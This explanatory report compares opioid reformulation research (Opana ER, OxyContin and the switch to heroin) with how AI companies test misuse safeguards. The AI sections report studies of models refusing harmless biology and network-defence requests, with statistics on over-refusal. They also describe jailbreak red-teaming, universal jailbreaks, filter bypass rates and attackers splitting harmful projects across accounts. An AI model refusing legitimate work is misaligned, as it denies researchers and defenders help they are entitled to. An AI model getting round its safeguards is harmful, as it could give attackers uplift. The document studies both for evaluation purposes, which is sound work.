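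*FDA Advisory Committees Want Restrictions on Oxymorphone Hydrochloride ER* (Scott, 2017) reported that the committees voted 18 to 8, with one abstention, that the benefits of the new Opana ER no longer outweighed its risks. The vote was not a clear call for withdrawal, because members were split between taking the drug off the market and strictly limiting who could prescribe it, according to Citeline's *Opana ER Looking At REMS*.

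On June 8, the FDA asked Endo to remove the drug. The agency had never before sought to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the public health consequences of abuse. FDA (2017) cited the shift to injecting, the HIV and hepatitis C outbreak and the blood disorder. Janet Woodcock, director of the agency's drug center, said the product had "dangerous unintended consequences".

Endo agreed on July 6 to stop selling Opana ER, which had brought in $158.9 million in 2016. But Endo (2017) maintained that the drug was safe and effective "when used as intended", and that neither the FDA's request nor its own decision implied otherwise. This did not really answer the FDA, which was also counting harm to people who abused the drug and had not claimed that it harmed patients who swallowed it as directed. On abuse, Endo said only that it had taken "significant steps" against misuse.

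The FDA had good reason to act without knowing the size of the harm. The new tablet's main advantage over the old one was supposed to be that it deterred abuse, but the agency had never accepted that it meaningfully reduced abuse. Meanwhile, the tablet itself had likely caused a blood disorder and had plausibly contributed to an HIV outbreak.

The amount of injecting that the withdrawal prevented is harder to estimate. Generic slow-release oxymorphone and the fast-acting tablets stayed on sale, as RADARS System (2019) noted. People who had injected Opana ER could switch to the generic, which already had a higher rate of snorting per tablet dispensed in the NAVIPPRO data than any of the opioids the FDA compared it with.

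## Population studies of the move from OxyContin to heroin

In the surveillance studies of reformulated OxyContin, anyone who switched from the tablet to heroin looked like a success for the reformulation. The heroin death rate in the United States had changed little since 1999, but it rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise the new tablet caused.

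### A turning point in September 2010

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested whether the trend in heroin deaths changed when OxyContin was reformulated. They treated every month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point. For each month, they fitted one curve to the national heroin death rate before it and another to the rate after it. They then chose the month at which the two curves differed most clearly, which was September 2010, the month after Purdue stopped shipping the old tablet.

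Shipments of oxycodone also stopped rising in the third quarter of 2010. The US Drug Enforcement Administration tracks seven other opioids, and none had a statistically significant downturn in that quarter. A general crackdown on opioid prescribing would probably have reduced some of those too. But something else affecting mainly oxycodone could have happened in the same months, so the researchers also compared states.

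### Comparing states with high and low misuse

No state kept the old tablet, but states differed in how common its misuse had been. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) measured this with a national household survey that shows people pictures of pills and asks which ones they have taken without a prescription or only for the feeling. From 2004 to 2009, the share of people who had misused OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people toward heroin, heroin deaths should have risen more in states with more earlier misuse, such as Rhode Island.

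Their basic model for each state and year is

heroin death rate = state effect + year effect + δ × earlier misuse rate + error.

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for anything that affects all states equally, such as a national fall in heroin prices. The model has a separate δ for each year, which measures how much more the death rate has changed, relative to 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier misuse.

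Suppose 0.4 percent of people in one state misused OxyContin and 0.9 percent in another, and both states had 1.0 heroin deaths per 100,000 people before the change. Afterwards, the death rates are 2.2 and 3.45. The second state's death rate rose by 1.25 more than the first's, and its misuse rate was 0.5 percentage points higher, so δ is 1.25 / 0.5 = 2.5.

This reasoning assumes that heroin deaths in high-misuse and low-misuse states would have followed the same trend if Purdue had kept the old tablet. Nobody can test that directly, but the trends were similar before 2010, and earlier OxyContin misuse had almost no correlation with the heroin death rate (0.019).

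Misuse also needs to have fallen more in states where it had been higher. It fell by nearly half in the quarter of states with the most misuse and rose slightly in the quarter with the least. For each extra point of earlier misuse, the rate fell by 0.8 points more when measured from 2008–2009, but only 0.4 points more when measured from the earlier survey years. Misuse in some of the high-misuse states may therefore have been unusually high just before the change, and part of the fall might have happened anyway.

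### Effects on heroin deaths and total deaths

In their preferred estimate, Alpert and colleagues found that each additional percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the reformulation was associated with 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. A full point is larger than the gap in misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island. A more typical difference between states (one standard deviation, or about 0.23 points) was associated with 0.57 more deaths per 100,000, roughly half the average heroin death rate before the reformulation.

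More people also entered treatment for heroin in the high-misuse states, which suggests that heroin use spread and that the extra deaths did not come only from existing users buying more dangerous heroin.

The study's best-known figure is that the reformulation may explain up to 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. To get it, the economists calculated what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse. In the invented example above, heroin deaths in such a state would have risen from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000, and the model would attribute any rise beyond that to the reformulation. In the real data, the national rate rose by 101 percent, and the model predicts a rise of only 21 percent without the reformulation. No state had zero misuse, so the calculation extrapolates beyond the data, and the 80 percent figure is best read as an upper estimate. The finding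 that heroin deaths rose more in high-misuse states doesn't depend on that figure.

The effect on total overdose deaths is less clear. Alpert and colleagues concluded that the reformulation had no net effect in its first three years, because extra heroin deaths offset any fall in deaths from prescription opioids. They estimated that total deaths rose, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no change. Deaths from prescription opioids had also been growing faster in high-misuse states before 2010, which weakens the comparison for those deaths.

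To account for the availability of heroin, Evans and colleagues sorted states into four groups by whether oxycodone shipments and heroin deaths were each above or below the median before the August 2010 reformulation. Heroin deaths grew faster after the reformulation in all four groups, and growth increased most in states that were high on both measures. In those states, the extra growth was enough to double the earlier death rate in about a year and a half.

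They then counted deaths from heroin and other opioids together. Growth in these combined deaths slowed in three of the four groups, but not in the states with high oxycodone shipments and high heroin deaths. Among states with high oxycodone shipments, the difference between those with high and low heroin deaths was statistically significant (*p* = 0.014).

The economists' abstract states that, for the country as a whole, "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", a line that Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018) repeated. This claim is stronger than their test supports. They looked for a change in the national trend of combined opioid and heroin deaths and could not rule out zero change. That result is consistent with one-for-one replacement, but also with a modest net rise or fall in deaths.

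### What people in treatment did instead

State death rates can't show who switched drugs. Cicero and Ellis (2015), in *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, used a survey of people entering drug treatment. The survey covered almost 11,000 people at 150 facilities in 48 states, according to Social Work Today (2015).

The researchers asked a smaller group of OxyContin users how they had responded to the new tablet. Alpert and colleagues put this group at 153 people and Evans and colleagues at 244, but both report the same main results. About a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and about 70 percent of those had switched to heroin, or about 23 percent of everyone asked. Only 3 percent said they had stopped abusing drugs.

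Many others kept using OxyContin. Abuse of the drug fell quickly at first, but from 2012 to 2014 between 25 and 30 percent of people entering treatment still reported abusing it in the past month. Among 88 people who had used both versions, 38 had moved from snorting or injecting to swallowing, 30 had found ways to defeat the new tablet, and 20 had only ever swallowed OxyContin.

These answers are direct evidence that people switched to heroin, which can only be inferred from the state comparisons. They are a poor guide to how often people switched, because everyone surveyed was entering treatment. The survey missed people who had quit opioids without help, so the 3 percent figure is almost certainly too low for OxyContin users in general. Washington University's *Harder-to-abuse OxyContin doesn't stop illicit use* (2015) reports that the survey was part of the RADARS surveillance system,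 which collected subscription fees from 14 drug companies. This industry funding is unlikely to explain the heroin finding.

### Earlier trends, pill mills and survey errors

Compton and colleagues argued in a 2016 review that the reformulation was not a main cause of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but reply that this doesn't explain why the rise became so much steeper in 2010, or why it did so mainly in states with high OxyContin misuse.

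Other changes in the supply of opioids are harder to rule out. Florida was closing its pill mills in 2010 and 2011, and people from many eastern states had been buying tablets there. States were also introducing databases that let doctors see a patient's other prescriptions. The table shows how the main estimate changed when the economists allowed for these and other problems.

| Version of the analysis | Extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, per point of earlier misuse |
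| --- | --- |
| Preferred estimate, with controls for state drug policies | 2.5 |
| Also controlling for misuse of all prescription painkillers | 3.6 |
| Without Florida | 2.7 |
| Without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia | 2.2 |
| Western states only | 2.7 (much less precise) |
| Misuse measured only in 2004–2005 | 2.7 |
| Misuse measured only in 2008–2009 | 1.3 |

The control for misuse of all painkillers is the most informative of these checks. Deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse was high. If broad opioid policies had driven people to heroin, deaths should have risen most where painkiller misuse in general was high. Changes in unemployment and heroin prices did not follow the same pattern as the deaths, and neither did cocaine deaths in those years.

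Evans and colleagues found that Florida's pill mills played some role in the rise in heroin deaths. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, heroin deaths rose 4.5-fold in states whose residents had probably used the Florida clinics and 3.5-fold elsewhere. They concluded that the crackdown on the clinics could explain at most a quarter of the increase in the first group of states. The clearest change in those states' trend came in October 2011, when the full set of Florida's reforms took effect.

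Another possible weakness is that the misuse rates come from a survey about illegal behavior. Earlier checks of the survey found that people answered accurately about marijuana, cocaine and heroin in 68 to 96 percent of cases, but there was no comparable figure for painkillers. Random errors would obscure differences between states and make the estimated effect too small. Errors would exaggerate the effect only if they were related to later changes in heroin use, which seems unlikely. Using official shipments of oxycodone instead of survey answers gave a similar pattern. However, the estimate based on 2008–2009 alone is only half the size of the preferred one. Survey noise explains part of the difference, and temporary spikes in misuse just before the new tablet arrived might also contribute.

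### Generic oxycodone and West Virginia

People who disliked the new OxyContin could also buy other oxycodone tablets. *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (2021) argues for a wider definition of the market and its substitutes. In *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024) describe a similar analysis, according to which most people who misused OxyContin switched to generic oxycodone and turned to illegal opioids later, when generic prescriptions fell.

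Lundstrom and colleagues tested a similar idea in West Virginia, where most of the opioid tablets that arrived from 2006 to 2014 were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. They used data on 9,419 opioid overdose deaths from 2005 to 2020 to estimate when the share involving heroin or illegal synthetic opioids began to rise. They tried three starting points, each with a delay of three or six months, and compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better, and they treated a difference of two or more as meaningful.

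| Starting point, with a six-month delay | AIC for illegal opioids |
| --- | --- |
| Reformulation of OxyContin, third quarter of 2010 | −185.6 |
| Peak number of tablets shipped, third quarter of 2011 | −189.4 |
| Peak total strength of tablets shipped, fourth quarter of 2012 | −180.7 |

The peak in tablet numbers fits best, and the researchers concluded that shrinking supplies may have mattered more than the new OxyContin. But this result depends on measuring supply by the number of tablets. Measured by total strength, which counts an 80-milligram tablet as eight 10-milligram ones, supply peaked more than a year later, and that date fits worse than the date of the reformulation. The study also covers only one state, with no comparison state, so something else that happened there in 2011 could explain the better fit.

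West Virginia is also one of the states that Evans and colleagues linked to Florida's pill mills, and the turning point they found for those states comes soon after West Virginia's tablet shipments peaked. Both findings could therefore be right, since the loss of cheap tablets may have mattered more in West Virginia and the reformulation may have mattered more in states with little connection to Florida.

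Total oxycodone shipments stopped rising after August 2010, whereas they should have kept rising if everyone had swapped OxyContin for generics. Overall, the evidence supports a substantial effect of the new tablet on heroin deaths, but it is much less certain that the tablet caused most of the national increase.

### Fentanyl, total deaths and crime

*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) extended the state comparison to 2017. By then, illegally made fentanyl, an opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, had spread through the drug supply. A state with OxyContin misuse one standard deviation higher before the reformulation had 4.7 more overdose deaths from all drugs per 100,000 people in 2017. It had 4.5 more deaths per 100,000 involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, and 1.3 more involving cocaine. These figures overlap because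 more than one drug can contribute to a death.

Their explanation is that the new tablet sent more customers to illegal sellers, who met the demand by stretching heroin with cheap fentanyl. Sellers may then have mixed fentanyl into cocaine too. Cocaine deaths that didn't involve a synthetic opioid changed little, which fits this account, although some people may have chosen to take both drugs.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation added 1.7 overdose deaths per 100,000 people nationwide in 2013 and 11.6 in 2017. They calculated the 2017 figure by multiplying the estimated effect of each percentage point of earlier misuse (20.4 deaths per 100,000) by the average misuse rate (0.567 percent). That figure would mean that the reformulation more than doubled the overdose death rate, and that the rate would have fallen after 2010 without it. Powell and Pacula warn that this extrapolates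 far beyond the data.

States could also diverge for other reasons over seven years. Sellers east of the Mississippi traditionally supplied powder heroin, which is easier to mix with fentanyl than the black tar heroin common in the West. If high-misuse states got fentanyl earlier, the model's estimate of OxyContin's effect could include some of fentanyl's effect. Powell and Pacula point out that misuse varied considerably even between neighboring states, so a split between East and West is unlikely to explain the whole result. The direction of their result is plausible, but the figure of 11.6 deserves little confidence.

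Other researchers have since applied the same design to crime and family welfare. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, used state data from 2001 to 2019 and reported increases in drug arrests and motor vehicle theft. They examined eight outcomes, so one or two positive results are weaker evidence than they would be if no other outcomes had been tested. Arrests also depend on what the police choose to pursue. Zhao and Sun mention another study that found no significant effect on the number of people starting heroin. That finding would be hard to reconcile with a large wave of new users, but a household survey can easily miss people who use heroin.

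### The new tablet in Australia and Canada

There is no clear evidence that the same change raised heroin use in Australia or Canada. Before Australia got the new OxyContin in April 2014, researchers there had recruited about 600 people who tampered with opioid medicines, and they interviewed most of them again in the months afterward. Degenhardt, Bruno and colleagues reported in *The introduction of a potentially abuse deterrent oxycodone formulation* (2015) that OxyContin injecting fell, with no clear switch to other drugs. This design can follow individuals from one drug to another, which none of the required US studies could do. But the follow-up covered only a few months, and the American increase in heroin deaths took years.

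Canada is a poor test of whether crush-resistant tablets lead to heroin use. In 2012, as its patents were expiring, Purdue Canada replaced OxyContin with the crush-resistant OxyNEO. According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), six other companies then began making generic slow-release oxycodone without deterrent features. Anyone who wanted to crush a tablet could use a generic, so even if heroin use stayed level, that would not show that the change was harmless.

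The generics also gave Purdue a commercial reason to want deterrent features made compulsory. In its brochures, the company called OxyNEO "far safer" and noted in small print that the clinical significance was not yet established. From 2013 to 2017, Canadian politicians debated whether to require deterrent features. A House of Commons committee heard nine witnesses in favor, five skeptical and four with mixed views. A Senate committee recommended deterrent features for all prescription opioids with abuse potential. Health Canada, the national drug regulator, proposed rules in 2015, but the government dropped them in 2016, and a separate bill also failed.

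Supporters argued that a mandate would protect patients and make diversion and misuse harder. Opponents doubted that the tablets worked, distrusted Purdue because of its part in the crisis, and warned of a shift to more dangerous illegal drugs. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues note that some prominent researchers who supported a mandate belonged to organizations with close links to the drug industry. There was good evidence for some of Purdue's claims about tampering, and the company's interest doesn't make any of them false. But most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve snorting or injecting tablets, so even a very effective deterrent could have prevented only a minority of those deaths.

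### When less abuse of one drug means fewer deaths

The effect on deaths depends on how many people who give up OxyContin switch to another drug, and how dangerous that drug is. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15 percent of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of people who use heroin. Suppose 1,000 people give up OxyContin. At the painkiller rate, 1.5 of them would have died each year. If 300 switch to heroin and the other 700 stop using opioids, 1.5 still die. If more than 300 switch, deaths rise, even if most of the 1,000 have quit opioids.

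Both death rates are rough averages. People who crushed OxyContin probably faced a higher risk than the typical recreational user, so the true break-even point may be above 300. Fentanyl lowers the break-even point. If it raised the yearly risk of death from heroin use to 1 percent, 150 people switching would be enough to cancel the benefit.

How many people switch drugs depends partly on what else they can get. This may explain why, among states with high oxycodone shipments, combined deaths slowed only where heroin was scarce. Access to addiction treatment also matters, because it gives people an alternative to finding a new supplier. Similarly, whether a person blocked by one AI model switches to another depends partly on which other models are available.

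Over a longer period, a harder tablet could save lives by keeping new people from becoming addicted. Evans and colleagues calculated that this might eventually prevent about 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year. Powell and Pacula looked for an early sign of this effect in records of people entering treatment for the first time. For most of the period to 2017, first admissions for heroin rose faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest.

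## Refusal tests and red-teaming of AI models before release

Purdue spent years seeking a label that said the new OxyContin reduced abuse. AI companies word their own claims about safeguards, and so far they have mostly not gone as far as claiming that the safeguards reduce misuse.

### What the companies claim

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anthropic can offer Fable to everyone because of its safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The claim about safeguards is therefore also Anthropic's justification for the release. Similar claims appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google (2026) describes its safeguards in an update on AI responsibility. The table sorts the wording of these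 documents by the four strengths of claim.

| Company | Wording | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Safeguards "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in biology and cybersecurity | Property |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse" | Property, with a stated purpose |
| Google | Filters and instructions "provide additional layers of protection" | Property |
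| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Property |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Refusals, blocks and bans "create meaningful friction" | Expectation |
| OpenAI, earlier safeguards | "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident" | Closest to a reduction, for one event |

The claim about friction depends on how many answers an attacker needs. OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting through because it hypothesizes that someone planning a biological or chemical attack would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. The same safeguards would offer less protection against a crime that takes only one good answer.

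The Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI controlled its own training and testing. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the incident, and believes they would have. This claim is about an outcome, but it covers one past event and relies on a reconstruction of it. None of the six statements is a claim that misuse of a product fell.

Anthropic also wrote that the US government researchers who tested Fable 5's safeguards "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That phrase contains no number that readers could compare with other results.

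### Refusal rates on fixed prompts

The simplest measure of a safeguard is the share of harmful requests in a fixed set that the model refuses. OpenAI tested three generations of models on the same jailbreak prompts, without the filters it adds in its products.

| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
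| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra's apparent jump from almost no resistance to almost complete resistance in biology within one generation comes from a comparison that favors the new model. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally robust models each fail against 10 percent of attacks, and whether an attack beats one is unrelated to whether it beats the other. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first will resist none of them and the second will resist about 90 percent. The FDA had a similar objection to Endo's 79 percent figure for Opana ER, because the baseline may have been too high.

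Some of Astra's improvement is probably real. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that could adapt to its answers. But OpenAI warns that the older models' scores don't represent their performance on real traffic.

OpenAI also tests biology refusals with a set of synthetic prompts, red-teaming prompts and prompts from real use. On the severe prompts in this set, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3 percent of the time and Astra 99.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10 percent on the other set of severe biology prompts, so a refusal rate means little unless readers know where the prompts came from.

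Fixed test sets also become less informative over time. Developers train against known attacks, and once every new model scores near 100 percent, the test can no longer show which safeguards are better. OpenAI introduced harder prompts partly because its models were already scoring close to the maximum on its standard safety tests.

### Anthropic's filter trials

A cleaner comparison tests one model with and without the safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) did this with Anthropic's filters. It focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most harmful questions in a field. Of 10,000 generated attack prompts, 86 percent succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4 percent against Claude with the filters. Because the attacks were the same, the filters are the obvious explanation for the difference.

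Even a 4.4 percent success rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.956²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who fails may repeat the same mistake or learn from it. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers account for this by passing a model only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

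Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unguarded model's, though some participants extracted some harmful information.

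Anthropic's two best-known figures from this work describe different filters. The prototype went thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, but it refused far too many harmless requests for commercial use. The more practical version, which the researchers tested on the automated attacks, increased refusals in real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power than a model without filters.

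In February 2025, Anthropic opened a filtered model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

This result is consistent with the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak. If successes occur at random at a constant rate, finding none in *T* hours rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/*T*. For 4,720 hours, that limit is one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours, which is higher than the public's rate of one per 3,700 hours. The assumption is crude, because testers learn as they go and experts achieve more per hour than beginners. But the calculation shows that finding no jailbreak rules out little, even after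 a large effort.

### Fewer bypasses and lower costs

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four designs. They counted a bypass as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Filter design | Attempts | Serious bypasses | Per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
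| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter that also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design's bypass rate is about a quarter of the first one's, but that figure depends on a single bypass of the last design. If the two designs were equally easy to bypass and the 14 bypasses were spread at random across all the attempts on them, the last design would have had one or none about 15 percent of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards during the series. The evidence that the last design is more robust is therefore only suggestive. The saving is clear, since the last design adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running a model, according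 to Anthropic.

Expert hours are a more natural measure of difficulty than attempts, but they show no clear trend here. Four universal jailbreaks against the first design took an average of 27 hours, and the only one against the second took 100. Serious bypasses of the two-stage filter took an average of 33 hours, and the only bypass of the last design took 30. These figures mix universal jailbreaks with less complete ones, and each covers at most five cases.

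The result also depends on who is testing. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage filter, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI measures much of its red-teaming effort in computer time. One part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU hours, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find them. GPU hours can't be converted into expert hours, so Astra's figure doesn't show whether Astra is harder to bypass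 than Anthropic's models.

### What a successful bypass is worth

An attacker can get past a filter and still receive poor help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which it normally scored 74 percent. It scored 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32 percent under another, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A test that counts every bypass equally would overstate the danger of the second jailbreak. But the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that preserve more of the model's ability.

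Testers have several advantages over real attackers. In Anthropic's public trial, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. OpenAI let its internal testers read the model's reasoning and the rules behind its safeguards.

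Real attackers can also keep trying for months, pass a working method to others and stop once they have the one answer they need. OpenAI's threat model includes people who divide a harmful project into permissible steps across several accounts or products. A test that grades one request at a time won't detect this. Attackers can give up on Claude and try another model, but testers can't, just as volunteers in the OxyContin snorting trial could not choose heroin.

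### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, therefore object to ranking models by refusal rate. Their preferred measure is

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. In the *RefusalBench* results, nine models refused at least 95 percent of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but they also refused between 3 percent (Grok 4.20) and 91 percent (Kimi K2.6) of harmless ones.

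The biosecurity organization SecureBio ran a similar test on Astra with its safeguards on, using the benchmark described in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from 1 percent. *J* rose from 65 to 78 points, which is a real improvement if the two kinds of error matter equally, though a biologist whose work the model now blocks might weigh them differently.

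The worst results come from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The hazardous requests looked ordinary, and the danger became clear only from analyzing the attached data.

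The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, three times on each task. The combinations refused 7 to 74 percent of routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks. The two rates were closely correlated (*r* = 0.91), so systems that refused more hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more routine ones and were not much better at telling the two apart. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which often acted before the model had examined the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 percent of routine tasks, while the model itself declined 4 percent.

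The design of the test partly explains these results. The hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the routine ones contained terms such as "pathogen". The authors also stress that an ideal system might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. So the finding that models refused more routine than risky work applies to deliberately difficult cases, not to biology questions in general. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and that wrongful refusals mostly involved topics close to dangerous ones. Still, people who want to cause harm have good reason to make their requests look ordinary, so a filter that reacts mainly to vocabulary is weak against the requests it most needs to catch.

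Filters can also flag dangerous requests for reasons unrelated to the danger. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a test of six freely available filters on 73 of the same tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, flagging 76 percent of them, but it also flagged 55 percent of legitimate research. Its weapons category flagged legitimate work 34 times and threats 3 times. It caught threats mainly under a category for abuse of computer code, apparently because the tasks included scripts or data files. Anthropic and OpenAI don't use these filters, and most of them weren't built for biology. Better results are possible, since LatchBio later found that xAI's Grok 4.6 had the best combined score of any model it had tested.

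Wrongful refusals can also help attackers. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analyzed 2,390 real requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Models refused 12.2 percent of all requests and 43.8 percent of those about making systems harder to attack. Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". If defenders lose more help than attackers do, a safeguard could reduce misuse of the model while making successful break-ins more common.

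This is consistent with the 0.05 percent refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured across all real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most people never ask about viruses or malware, so a rate calculated over all traffic barely reflects the burden on specialists. A low overall rate also doesn't mean that most refusals are correct. For example, a hypothetical filter might refuse 500 of a million exchanges, or 0.05 percent. If only 50 of the million were harmful and the filter caught 45 of them, the other 455 refusals were mistakes.

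A cautious filter can divert many requests unnecessarily. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that about 85 percent fewer exchanges went to a weaker model. By Anthropic's revised standard, most of the earlier diversions were unnecessary. In cybersecurity, by contrast, the filter Anthropic had added before bringing Fable 5 back flagged more harmless coding requests.

### The UK institute's five principles

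The AI Security Institute has proposed five steps for judging safeguards. The table sets them beside what OpenAI published for Astra.

| Step | What the institute recommends | OpenAI's account of Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the requirement | Say what the safeguards must prevent, by whom and under which assumptions | Must stop attackers from using Astra to break into well-defended critical systems; describes severe scenarios |
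| Make a plan | List the safeguards, including measures to keep them effective | Refusal training, filters, account restrictions and vetted access |
| Gather evidence | Use red-teaming, fixed prompts or automated attacks, and involve outsiders | All three, with SecureBio and four private organizations |
| Plan reassessment | Retest regularly as new jailbreaks appear | Continued testing and a rapid-response program |
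| Judge sufficiency | Explain why the evidence meets the requirement, and let others review the reasoning | Public summary of an internal report; OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |

Stating the requirement first may be the most useful step, because otherwise a company can run many tests and then pick a flattering result. The FDA's rule that companies choose hypotheses and comparators before collecting data serves the same purpose. But the FDA reviews a drug maker's evidence itself, while the institute's steps let the company set its own requirement and decide whether the requirement has been met.

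The institute's paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, defines these safeguards as measures that stop users from "eliciting harmful information or actions" from a model. A company could therefore follow all five of the paper's steps carefully without learning whether fewer people misuse its product.

### The claim these tests can support

Red-teaming is the closest AI equivalent of the laboratory tests in which staff try to defeat a tablet's abuse-deterrent features. Both measure how much effort a bypass takes, and both are more informative when testers try the same methods on a comparator. The FDA allows some drug labels to say "expected to deter", with a caveat, based on laboratory tests alone.

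AI test results go out of date faster than drug trial results because a company can replace a filter at any time, for better or worse, while a tablet stays the same after approval. The company can also fix a weakness for all its users at once, which a drug maker can't do for tablets already sold. But a text-only jailbreak can spread online and work for anyone who copies it until the company notices.

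These tests also have no equivalent of the drug trials' question about willingness to take a drug again, so they don't measure whether a person who is refused gives up, rewords the request or opens another model. By the FDA's standard, the best filter trials would support a statement such as: "In tests by paid attackers, these filters blocked most attempts to get detailed weapons information, and we expect them to make such misuse of this model harder. Determined users may still find a bypass or use another model."

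## Human trials and risk models of AI misuse

A filter that blocks most attacks reduces harm only if the model behind it would have helped the attackers. Researchers call that help uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI model, beyond what conventional tools allow. They want AI safety research to measure it directly, with human participants, because current testing relies mostly on fixed question sets, outside annotators and red-teaming.

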